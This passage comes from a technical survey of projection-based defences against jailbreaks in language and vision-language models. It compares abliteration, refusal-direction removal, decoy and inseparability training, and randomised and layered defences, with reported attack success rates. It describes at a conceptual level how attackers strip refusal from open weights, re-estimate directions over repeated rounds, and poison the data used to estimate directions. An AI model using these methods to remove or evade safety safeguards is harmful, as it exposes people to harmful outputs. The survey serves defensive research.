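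TBOP probably fails partly because of where it applies the projection. It edits the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, which determines only the first token of the reply. Later tokens depend on the edit only through that first token. Changing the first token is often enough to turn an answer into a refusal on ordinary requests, especially since Han and colleagues stop generation as soon as a phrase like "I'm sorry" appears. But an attacker who optimises the image for harmful text can still influence every later token. JRS-Rem also acts only at the start of the reply, but it edits earlier layers, whose activations the model continues to use when generating later tokens.

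JRS-Rem may therefore be stronger than TBOP, but its attacker also had less freedom, being limited to one patch on a quarter of the image. Nobody appears to have run the same attack on both defences, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 14% and 78% comes from the defences and how much from the tests.

### Other defences that remove directions

Unlike Wei and colleagues, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that image jailbreaks work by making harmful requests look safe to the model. A linear classifier they trained to detect harmful text labelled about 70% of harmful requests with images as safe. Their defence, ShiftDC, estimates a safety direction from harmful and harmless text, then removes the part of the image-induced shift that lies along it. CMRM, an earlier defence by Liu and colleagues, subtracts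 the whole shift that a blank image would cause.

Wei and colleagues compared both defences with their own competing defence, JRS-Rem. On HADES, ShiftDC reduced the attack success rate on LLaVA only from 84.9% to 72.9%, and CMRM reduced it to 74.5%. ShiftDC did much better on ShareGPT4V-7B, where the rate fell from 71.7% to 26.5%. Neither ShiftDC nor CMRM faced an informed attacker in these tests.

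*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several directions at three layers in each of five models. The paper's own candidate was the average shift caused by harmless images. Subtracting it in the middle of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusals of harmful requests from 15.9% to 61.9%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The paper's candidate beat the random control in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

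The size of the improvement depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Across the 15 combinations, refusals rose by an average of 41 percentage points when Yin and colleagues looked for refusal phrases at the start of the reply. The average rise was only 8 points when they used a language model as the judge, because it had already classified 81% to 95% of the undefended replies as refusals. The direction also had to be estimated separately for each model family. The directions for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost perpendicular, and neither direction helped the other model.

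Their audit also includes directions labelled "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like", but these don't match the original defences well. For example, the CMRM-like direction compares refused and accepted text prompts, whereas Wei and colleagues and Han and colleagues describe CMRM as removing the shift caused by an image. Yin and colleagues' own candidate is closer to that description. The audit's scores are therefore evidence about the particular directions tested rather than the published defences.

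Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. They warn that an informed attacker could design an image that shifts activations mostly outside the removed direction, and they leave testing this for future work.

*EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reverses the approach by listing the directions to keep. It looks for directions along which a model's embeddings (the numbers that represent its inputs) vary more than random noise would, and keeps those that seem most stable under attack. It then projects each input onto the subspace they span and discards the rest. Against GCG, an automated attack, it reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 85.7% to 16.9%, and it did nearly as well against two other automated attacks.

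Darabi and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but they don't state that the attacks were optimised through the projection.

Darabi and colleagues simulated how EigenShield's protection depends on the angle between the subspace that the attack uses and the subspace that the defence keeps. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. With EigenShield, it succeeded 5% of the time when the two subspaces were at right angles, 20% at 60 degrees and 45% at 30 degrees. Darabi and colleagues concede that no projection of this kind can stop an attack that lies within the directions it keeps. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to defeat the PCA defences for image classifiers.

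EigenShield's scores may also overstate how well it works. For the models that read images, Darabi and colleagues count an attack as successful when a toxicity classifier flags the output. They also measure toxicity on clean inputs, but they don't measure whether the model still answers ordinary questions correctly, so some of the improvement could come from damaged output.

### An outside attack on a text defence

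JBShield is one of the few defences of this general kind that outsiders have attacked, though it is not a strict projection. It flags prompts and can also edit activations, adding a fixed amount of a "toxic" direction to strengthen the signal that a prompt is harmful and subtracting a fixed amount of a "jailbreak" direction. Derya and Sunar had full knowledge of the defence and could add a suffix to each prompt. Their attack got past the detector, and it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time when the editing was in place. After they recalibrated JBShield with a different number of examples and attacked it again, the figure reached 38.0%.

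These are shares of the requests for which the search produced a suffix, and they equal about 27 and 35 harmful answers out of all 100 requests. The jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold for every suffix, so JBShield should have been subtracting the jailbreak direction while these attacks succeeded. Derya and Sunar designed the attack to evade the detector, not the edit, and an attack aimed at the edit might do better.

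This is a reason for caution about JRS-Rem, because JBShield had also withstood an informed attack by its developers. But the result doesn't carry over directly, because JBShield subtracts a fixed amount, whereas JRS-Rem removes all of the image's effect along its direction.

The table puts the evidence side by side. An arrow shows attack success without and with the defence, unless the cell gives another measure.

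| Defence | What it removes | Ordinary attacks | Informed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRS-Rem | The image's shift along a jailbreak direction, above a threshold | 84.9% → 12.4% | 6% to 14%, compared with 12% for an uninformed attack |
| TBOP | 32 directions of shift caused by a blank image | 38.9% → 5.1% | 82.3% → 78.1% (7B) and 60.6% → 60.0% (13B), though the attacker's knowledge is unclear |
| ShiftDC | The image's shift along a safety direction | 84.9% → 72.9% | None in Wei and colleagues' tests |
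| CMRM | The shift caused by a blank image | 84.9% → 74.5% | None in Wei and colleagues' tests |
| Yin and colleagues' direction | The average shift caused by harmless images | Refusals rose from 15.9% to 61.9% | Left to future work |
| EigenShield | Everything outside a chosen subspace | 55.6% → 4.2% | 85.7% → 16.9% with GCG, apparently not optimised through the projection |
| JBShield's edit | A fixed amount of a jailbreak direction | 0% reported against the developers' own adapted attack | Up to 38.0% in Derya and Sunar's attack |

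The percentages come from different models, datasets and judges, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But they show that a defence's results against ordinary attacks predict little about its results against informed ones. TBOP, for example, has one of the lowest attack success rates for ordinary attacks and one of the highest for informed attacks.

Attackers can also target defences that read activations to decide when to act, by reshaping the activations so that the classifiers fail while the harmful behaviour remains. Bailey and colleagues showed this in work described by Derya and Sunar, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports it for four detectors.

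### Use outside research

The papers on JRS-Rem, TBOP and EigenShield describe experiments on openly available models and don't document any deployed product that uses projection. Yin and colleagues call their defence "baseline-strength rather than deployment-ready". Companies often keep the details of their safeguards private, so some may use projection without publishing anything about it.

The extra computation is unlikely to stop companies from using these defences. TBOP barely increases the time a model takes to answer, and JRS-Rem needs only two extra passes over the prompt. But both need access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary text interface would have to rely on the provider to add either defence.

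## What happens when the attacker does the projecting and the defender knows it?

In abliteration, the attacker downloads a model, estimates its refusal direction and projects it out of the weights. The developer knows this is likely and tries to make refusal survive. No other use of projection has been tested so often against an opponent who prepares for it. These tests show how well someone who controls a model's training can move a behaviour off a direction that someone else is about to remove.

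*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit of public repositories that found over 8,600 models with altered safety behaviour and tens of millions of downloads. A free tool called Heretic automates the search for the best edit and requires no expertise. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that abliterated versions of nearly every popular open model appear within days of the model's release.

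### Safeguards built for a different attack

Some developers had prepared for harmful fine-tuning instead. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that it keeps refusing afterwards. SEAM makes fine-tuning on harmful examples wreck the model's general performance. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked both defences without any training, using abliteration and prefilling. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there.

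These attacks raised success rates, most of which had been below 10%, to between 16% and 96%. On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration alone raised the success rate against SEAM from at most 2% to between 73% and 96%, depending on the test set. TAR held up better, at 26% on one test set, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, was 47%, compared with 68% for the original model.

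Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked. This measure suits an attacker who can check the answers, but it overstates how often a single edited model would answer. When one version was chosen in advance using separate prompts, the attack on SEAM succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests, 58% of BeaverTails requests and 8% of HarmBench requests. Five versions were enough to raise the HarmBench figure to 90%. The results for TAR on HarmBench are less clear. TAR already gave harmful answers to 29% of those requests without an attack, and Kuo and colleagues report both 33% and 77% for what they describe as the same full search.

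### Training refusal to survive removal

A developer can remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) call their version ReFAT in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. ReFAT usually removes the direction from every layer while the model reads a harmful request, and it re-estimates the direction every four training steps. The finished model runs with nothing removed. ReFAT cut the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B.

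Kuo and colleagues propose a similar method, ART. At each step, it finds the layer where abliteration does the most damage, then trains the abliterated model away from harmful answers. ART reduced the success of abliteration from 93% to 49% on Gemma-3-1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART.

The refusal direction moves while these methods train the model. For a third method, DeepRefusal, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that re-estimating the direction during training gave unstable results that often failed to switch refusal on and off, so DeepRefusal removes one direction computed in advance. This makes training steadier, but the attacker will estimate the direction on the finished model, where it may be different. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training addresses this by keeping every earlier direction removed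 as it adds new ones.

Extended refusal, by Abu Shairah and colleagues, spreads refusal over many token positions, so an edit estimated at one position presumably misses some of the refusal signal at the others. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original tests covered three models and one kind of abliteration, and did not compare extended refusal with any other defence.

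A defence that withstands one removal method can still fail against a stronger one. When Muhamed and colleagues tested a ReFAT-trained Llama-3-8B, standard abliteration succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Heretic, with 200 attempts to find a good edit, succeeded 85.3% of the time, close to its 88.7% on the undefended model.

### Spoiling the attacker's estimate

Other defences interfere with how the attacker finds the direction. AMRA, introduced in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), rewrites the layers that produce the refusal signal so they output small random vectors instead. It then corrects the later layers so they respond to these vectors as they did to the original signal.

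On Truong's scale, where higher means more refusal, abliteration lowered Gemma-2-9B's score from 7.1 to −16.0 without AMRA, but only from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. AMRA helped Llama-3-8B much less, raising its score after abliteration from 5.7 to 7.8. It also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school maths problems from 56% to 34%. AMRA only helps if no unprotected copy of the model is public, because an attacker could abliterate that copy instead.

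DDO, the defence from Muhamed and colleagues, leaves the refusal signal in place and rewrites a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a much larger decoy signal at right angles to it. Suppose harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 4 units along the refusal direction (1, 0), and the decoy adds 20 units at right angles. The attacker's difference of means is then (4, 20), about 79 degrees away from the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues prove that the overlap between the difference of means and the refusal direction is at most the size of the refusal part divided by the size of the whole difference, which here is 4/20.4, or about 0.2.

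A small overlap isn't enough to save refusal, however. Projecting out the difference of means removes all of the average difference, so it takes (4, 20) to (0, 0) and erases the refusal signal along with the decoy. Refusal survives if a later layer writes it after an earlier projection has removed the decoy. The activation is then (4, 0), and the refusal signal keeps 3.85 of its 4 units.

This may explain why Muhamed and colleagues found that, in models where a few layers control refusal, decoys have to come before those layers. It may also explain why random decoys at right angles to refusal did little. On Llama-3-8B, they reduced abliteration's success rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Decoys optimised against a simulated attack reduced it to 1.8%. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one processor.

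INSEP, from Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, tries to leave the attacker no difference to estimate. It fine-tunes the model to reduce

separability = (gap between the class averages)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

where all three quantities are measured along the difference of means. If the averages are 4 apart and each class has a variance of 2, separability is 16/4 = 4. Bringing the averages to within 1 of each other lowers it to 0.25. INSEP re-estimates the direction for every batch of prompts and trains on the prompts that are easiest to separate.

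LEACE would also equalise the averages, but doing so might remove refusal. INSEP therefore adds training terms that preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers, so refusal has to take some other form. Fel and colleagues saw the same kind of change when their classifier kept using a background they had tried to remove. The change defeated their intervention, but it is what the defender wants in INSEP.

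On Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker's direction originally ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 99.7% of the time. After INSEP it did so 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing. A better linear classifier could still separate them almost perfectly, but removing that classifier's direction didn't work as an attack either, with a harm score of 0.036 (on a scale from 0 to 1) compared with 0.395 on the undefended model. Refusal therefore didn't depend on the direction that best identified harmful prompts.

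### Seven defences against five attacks

Brugere and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of these defences, with seven defences, five attacks and eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights: standard abliteration, a version that corrects the zero point, Piras and colleagues' method for removing several directions, and Heretic. The fifth is prefilling. They scored each defended model as follows:

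composite = (1 − average harm) × (lowest behaviour score) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

The behaviour scores are the share of answers that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Broken text scores as harmless. Using the lowest of the three behaviour scores prevents a defence that produces such text from making up for it with good results elsewhere.

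The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Circuit Breakers, latent adversarial training and Booster are general safety defences that target other attacks.

| Defence | Average harm | Lowest behaviour score | MMLU | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.607 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.551 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.517 |
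| None | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.471 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.416 |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.291 |

AMRA had the lowest average harm, but only 54% of its answers were coherent, so its composite is 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85, or about 0.42. Its results also varied widely between training runs. Truong measured exam accuracy and how well the model predicts text, but not whether people could use its answers.

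INSEP had the best composite score on all eight models. It averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for no defence. When Brugere and colleagues counted only the most harmful attack on each model, INSEP still came first on seven of the eight.

Some of that lead may come from the set-up. Brugere and colleagues ran the rival defences with their published settings, and chose INSEP's training data partly through tests on one of the eight models. ReFAT's score is particularly surprising, because ReFAT did worse than no defence. Muhamed and colleagues tried several settings for ReFAT on a related model, Qwen3-8B, and cut abliteration's success rate from 90.7% to 8.4%, though only to 57.6% on Mistral-7B. But tuning doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions of most of the defences on Qwen2.5-7B, and the best rival reached 0.763.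 INSEP scored 0.776 there even against the attack it handled worst.

INSEP reduces separability at the last token of the prompt, where most of the attacks estimate their direction. When the attacker could also search the four tokens before it, the worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Extending INSEP to all five positions lowered this to 0.13 but took more than three times as many training steps.

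Brugere and colleagues admit a more important gap, which is that no attacker used an optimiser to search the defended model for a direction whose removal stops refusal, although the attackers did estimate their directions on that model. Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method does run such a search, and it doesn't need the averages to differ. INSEP's results show that it blocks attacks based on the difference of means and several related attacks, but the defended model may still have a refusal direction that can be removed.

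### Letting the attack succeed

Russinovich's Fool's Gold instead lets the attacker remove refusal but corrupts the answers. During training, it simulates abliteration and teaches the abliterated model to give fluent answers with a critical detail wrong. Separate training terms keep the released model's refusals and ordinary answers unchanged.

A model can be trained so that removing a direction triggers a behaviour. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to print a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. After training under simulated abliteration, the model printed the phrase in 0.55% of its normal responses and 99.98% of its responses after real abliteration. With ordinary training, it printed the phrase in 78% of its normal responses and 0.14% of those after abliteration.

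Seven of the eight models that Russinovich tested met the targets set in advance. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. A test that only checked whether the model complied would count nearly all of these answers as successful attacks.

An attacker can recover some correct answers by comparing many responses. Russinovich generated 64 answers to each request and took the most common value for each critical detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8% of requests on Qwen3-14B and 63% on Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on 100 answers from a different abliterated model also helped, cutting its rate of fatal flaws from 83% to 30%.

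The defence also needs every public copy to be protected. It has no effect on prompt-only jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. Wrong answers can also be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

### Who moves last?

A developer can move refusal at least partly off a known direction by training the model. But once the weights are public, the developer can't change the copies people have downloaded, and an attacker can estimate the direction again.

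Muhamed and colleagues tested such an attacker on Llama-3-8B. The attacker removed one direction, estimated another on the edited model, removed that too, and continued for up to eight rounds. The attack's highest success rates were 58% against RepBend (another defence that retrains the model), 60% against ReFAT, 65% against DDO and 75% against Circuit Breakers. Standard abliteration had succeeded less than 5% of the time against each of them. But the extra rounds damaged the models, whose chat-quality scores ended between 4.0 and 6.2 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for the original.

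Acting after the defender helps an attacker only if they can find where the defence has moved refusal. The attackers in Brugere and colleagues' tests also acted last, and they mostly failed against INSEP because it left little for the difference of means to detect. That makes the missing test with an optimised direction especially important. An attacker willing to train the model doesn't need to find a direction. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP's harm score was 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model, and none of the other defences did much better.

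In a projection defence, the defender removes the direction and the attacker wants the behaviour to survive. The advantage depends on who can retrain the model and who acts last.

| Setting | Who removes the direction | Who can move the behaviour through training | Who acts last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | Attacker | Developer, before release | Attacker |
| Projection in a downloadable model | Developer | Attacker | Attacker |
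| Projection in a fine-tuning service | Company | Customer, through the choice of data | Company, before it runs the model |
| Projection in a hosted model | Company | Company only | Attacker, until the company updates the defence |

An attacker who downloads the model has both advantages. A fine-tuning company is in a better position, because it can estimate the harmful direction again after the customer's training. But the company needs a much higher success rate than an abliterator, who has a useful tool even if the model answers only 60% of their harmful requests. A projection that blocks 60% of harmful answers is a poor defence. The success of repeated abliteration therefore doesn't mean that repeated projection would make a model safe.

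Attacker and defender no longer have the same options when the attacker controls only the model's inputs. INSEP trains the model to carry refusal in a new form, but this attacker can't train the model to do the same with harmful behaviour, so they need a route to that behaviour that already exists in the model.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence about those routes. They used four methods, including GCG, to collect prompts that jailbroke three models. On average, the prompts pushed activations away from the refusal direction. When Yu and colleagues reset the component along that direction to its average for plain harmful requests, all four methods became much less effective, with no visible loss in text quality. This reset is close to a projection defence, but the prompts were found without it in place, so none was designed to get around it.

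Yu and colleagues ran new GCG searches against the models trained with ReFAT. GCG's success rate fell from 27.1% to 13.3% on Llama-3-8B and from 63.5% to 16.6% on Mistral-7B. Some of the prompts that still worked on Llama made it answer in Italian or slang, unlike the instructions they had used to estimate the refusal direction. So even attackers who can't create a new route may find an existing one that the defender's examples didn't cover.

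## Does removing more directions, or updating them, save the defence?

When an attacker finds an attack that the projection doesn't block, the defender can remove more directions, update the list of removed directions as new attacks appear, keep that list secret or randomise it, or add other defences. Each repair helps against some attackers. Removing more directions has the clearest drawback, because each extra one takes away something the model may need.

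### Removing more directions

The best measurement of this trade-off comes from Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from text. Other researchers had retrained it to stop it drawing nudity. In *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that the concept was still there by learning an embedding (the 768 numbers that stand for a word) that made the retrained model draw nude figures again. They then projected this embedding out of the whole vocabulary, learned another from what was left, and repeated the process. Their defence, SubDefense, removes all the directions found this way.

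They then ran new attacks on the defended model. The hardest to stop was CCE, which lets the attacker feed the model any embedding, including ones that match no real word. The table compares CCE's success with the model's CLIP score, which measures how well the model's pictures match harmless captions.

| Directions removed (of 768) | CCE attack success | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | 30.13 |
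| 100 | 75.7% | 29.58 |
| 200 | – | 28.54 |
| 230 | 65.8% | – |
| 270 | 37.4% | – |
| 300 | – | 26.15 |
| 350 | 18.1% | 24.72 |
| 390 | 8.9% | – |

Removing the first 100 directions lowered attack success by less than ten points. Most of the protection came after the 230th, where the pictures also got worse fastest. The CLIP score fell by 1.6 over the first 200 directions and by 3.8 over the next 150.

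Attackers who had to use real text did much worse. With 100 directions removed, the success rate of an attack that optimises text prompts fell from 51.1% to 4.6%. On a different set of prompts, the rate fell only from 74% to 41%.

There doesn't seem to be a fixed list of directions to find. Chen and colleagues learned sets of 100 directions from separate halves of their example images. Two such sets scored about 0.31 on the overlap measure that Ponkshe and colleagues used, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.13 for random subspaces. Sets that differed only in their random seed scored 0.32. So two careful defenders would remove largely different subspaces, and an attacker's search could easily end up outside both.

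Ability suffers because the harmful directions consist of ordinary concepts. In a model that was supposed to have forgotten garbage trucks, the recovered directions drew on words such as "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". Removing 50 directions for Van Gogh lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts by 1.19, but it also lowered the score for Picasso by 0.54 and for Monet by 0.39. (Rembrandt's rose by 0.26, so the damage is hard to predict.)

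Small overlaps between the removed directions and useful features also add up. Suppose the model reads a useful feature along a direction that has a cosine of only 0.1 with each removed direction. By the arithmetic used earlier for a near miss, removing k perpendicular directions leaves √(1 − 0.01k) of the feature. Removing one direction leaves almost all of it, removing 20 leaves 0.89, removing 50 leaves 0.71, and removing 100 leaves nothing. A language model with 4,096 dimensions could perhaps lose 100 directions with less damage than an embedding with 768, because it has more room. But a larger space doesn't in itself reduce the overlap between harmful answers and ordinary knowledge.

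For language models, the closest measurements come from attackers who remove refusal. Muhamed and colleagues let an attacker remove more and more directions from a Llama-3-8B model protected by their decoys. Attack success was 4% with one direction removed, 29% with eight and 79% with 32, compared with 80% for the undefended model. Giving the attacker more examples hardly mattered, as success stayed between 6% and 12% with anything from 32 to 1,024 prompts of each kind. If an estimate is systematically wrong, more data won't correct it, but removing more directions may eventually remove the right one.

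Removing several directions in that setting can do little damage to the model's other abilities. Winninger removed five refusal directions from Qwen3-8B without lowering its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, though the 14-billion-parameter model's score dropped for reasons Winninger couldn't explain. Winninger limits the damage by removing the first direction completely and the others only in part. Partial removal suits an attacker, who only needs to weaken refusal, better than a defender, because removing 80% of a component leaves 20%, and an attacker can compensate by making the original component five times as large.

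Removing extra directions can also change the weights more without improving the defence. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes an adapter with two unrelated backdoors, one that produced a computer command and one that produced a phishing message in Chinese. Removing one direction reduced the success of both to zero. Removing a second increased the change to the weights from 21.5% to 32.3%, with no further benefit.

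### Updating the directions from new attacks

A company that hosts a model can collect successful attacks, estimate a direction from them and add it to the list of directions it removes. This should work better than updating during training. An attacker who controls only inputs can't make the model rebuild what the company removes, so each update should permanently block a route of attack.

But the people who send prompts also supply the data for the next estimate, and some of them may want to spoil it. Robust statistics studies how to estimate an average when someone has corrupted part of the data.

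Throwing out points that lie far from the rest doesn't stop an attacker from shifting the average. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, each with a variance of 1. A typical clean point then lies √4,096 = 64 units from the average. An attacker who controls 10% of the points can put them all 64 units away in the same direction. This moves the average by 6.4 units, even though no single point is unusually far out.

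The filter algorithm looks for points that pull together. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, describe a practical version, which works roughly like this:

1. Compute the average of the batch and find the direction along which the points vary most.
2. If the variance there is no larger than clean data would produce, return the average.
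3. Otherwise, remove the points that lie too far out along that direction and go back to step 1.

In the example, the variance along the attacker's direction is about 370 instead of 1, so the filter finds it immediately. The spectral signatures defence against poisoned images applies the same idea once instead of repeatedly.

Spreading the corruption across many directions doesn't help the attacker. To move the average by δ in some direction, a corrupted share ε must lie δ/ε away on average in that direction, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance there. If the corrupted points lie in many different directions, their effects on the average mostly cancel. So once no direction has excess variance, the average must be close to the true one. If clean data has a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the error is at most a constant times σ√ε, regardless of the number of dimensions or how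 the attacker arranges the corrupted points.

The guarantee needs three things, and they mostly disappear when a defence has to judge one prompt at a time:

| Assumption | Updating from a batch | Judging one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A large batch of data | A busy service has one | Fails, because a single point has no variance |
| A corrupted share below one half | Holds if the company limits how much each user contributes | Fails, because the attacker wrote the whole prompt |
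| A known limit on the variance of clean data | The company can estimate it from trusted data | Can carry over from earlier data, but an unusual harmless topic may exceed it |

The filter also has a different aim from the defence, because it only has to remove enough of the outliers that shift the average. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that in high dimensions nobody can identify outliers individually, even when they move the average a long way. The filter can safely leave in one harmful prompt in a million because it barely moves the average, but an attacker may want only one harmful answer.

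Even for batches, the bound above requires on the order of (d/ε) log d examples, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 10% corruption, d/ε alone is 40,960, while Wei and colleagues estimated their jailbreak direction from 100 examples. When examples are scarce, clean data has excess variance in some directions by chance. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) therefore adds a term of √(d/n) to the filter's threshold, where n is the number of examples. With this and similar changes, several methods did about as well as averaging only the clean points, as long as the clean data looked roughly Gaussian.

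In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples used to estimate steering directions in three language models. They used the ordinary difference of means on 800 pairs of examples, so their results should also apply to the directions in a projection defence. Corrupting up to 10–20% of the pairs did little harm. With more corruption, examples of a second behaviour could shift the direction towards that behaviour, so that steering for one trait also brought out another.

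Most of the robust estimators tested didn't help. One by Lee and Valiant did, by giving less weight to points far from the centre of the data. It was less reliable when the two behaviours had similar directions, which a careful attacker would probably arrange. Even a perfect estimate would only describe attacks the company has already seen.

### Keeping the directions secret or random

Secrecy can help only if a company keeps its weights private, and how much it helps depends on whether attackers can practise on a closely related model. Chen and colleagues learned attack embeddings on one retrained version of Stable Diffusion and used them on two others, where the success rate rose from about 23% without an attack to 77% and 80%. All three came from the same original model and shared its text encoder.

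Attacks transferred much less often between less closely related models. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) collected prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen model and tried each once on a Llama model with the same defence. Only 7% worked. A company that fine-tunes an open model should therefore expect less protection from secrecy than one that trains its own from scratch.

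An attacker may not need to learn much about the defence. Bayoumi and colleagues had a second language model write up to ten prompts for each of 100 harmful requests. The defence added warnings to the prompt and had the target model review its own answer. The attacker succeeded on 48 requests when it could read the replies, and on 41 when it was told only that each attempt had failed. A fixed set of prompts had succeeded on 11. Most of the gain came from trying again, which hiding the directions doesn't prevent.

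Some image defences apply a different random change each time, such as cropping or resizing, so that the attacker can't prepare for a particular one. Athalye and colleagues get around this with a method called expectation over transformation. If t is the random change and f is the score the attacker wants to raise, then

gradient of the average of f(t(x)) = average of the gradients of f(t(x))

The attacker samples several random changes, averages their gradients and moves the input x in that direction, which produces an input that works against most changes. Carlini and colleagues warn that even an enormous number of possible changes may not make the attack much harder, because an input that works against a moderate number of them often works against the rest.

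Some randomised defences have partly worked. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), attacks beat the deterministic defences with image changes smaller than 0.02 but needed changes above 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the setting, to beat two randomised ones. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports substantial robustness on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

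Removing directions picked at random from the whole space would be unpredictable, but probably as useless as it was against refusal in Winninger's larger models. The defender would have to pick from known harmful directions instead. If there are ten and the defence removes a random five for each request, half of the harmful signal survives on average, whereas removing all ten would leave none of it. The only reason to remove a random subset is to limit damage to the model.

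Randomness also helps attackers who keep trying, which is the main point of *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). If a random projection blocks a certain prompt nine times out of ten, an attacker who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The company could give each customer one fixed projection, but each customer could then search for gaps in it.

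### Combining projection with other defences

If one defence lets through 30% of attacks and another lets through 20%, the pair lets through 6% when their failures are unrelated, but 20% when every attack that beats the second also beats the first. An informed attacker will look for inputs that defeat both. *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested such attacks on three combined defences for image classifiers. Two had parts that were meant to complement each other, and the third combined three unrelated detectors. Adaptive attacks beat all three with only small changes to the images.

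Adding a projection to a defence that is already fairly strong looks more promising. Chen and colleagues applied SubDefense to STEREO, a version of Stable Diffusion trained against attacks. Removing 20 directions cut the success rate of a newly optimised attack from 21.7% to 6.7%. On the weaker version in the table above, the same attack still succeeded 42.3% of the time after they removed 100 directions. But this attack searches for directions the same way SubDefense does. Chen and colleagues don't report how STEREO with SubDefense performs against CCE, the attack that SubDefense struggled with.

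Latent adversarial training could cover directions that a defender has failed to list. During training, it searches for the push δ to the model's activations h that does the most harm, and then trains the model to behave well despite it:

minimise, over the weights, the largest loss(h + δ) for any δ no longer than ε

Projection removes pushes of any length along the listed directions, while this method trains against pushes in any direction up to a maximum length ε, so in principle each covers a gap in the other. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, found that the second method usually made models more robust to new kinds of attack than ordinary adversarial training did. It offers no guarantee, because the search may miss the worst push and an attacker may find one longer than ε. It can also damage the model, as it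 did in Brugere and colleagues' comparison.

Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both language models they tested. With ten attempts per request, the rate fell from 74.3% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 47.7% to 11.7% on Llama. But the models also refused more harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, with refusals rising from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

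Reviewing the finished answer helped more than adding a second kind of warning. On Qwen, with a fixed set of prompts, one kind of warning let through 20.3% of attacks, two kinds let through 18.3%, and two kinds plus the review let through 9.7%. The review also caused fewer unnecessary refusals than the warnings did. The second warning added little partly because the two kinds tended to fail on the same requests. Of the requests that got past one, 73% also got past the other, compared with the 60% expected if the failures were unrelated. A projection and a review of the answer work very differently, so their failures might overlap less, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test a projection.

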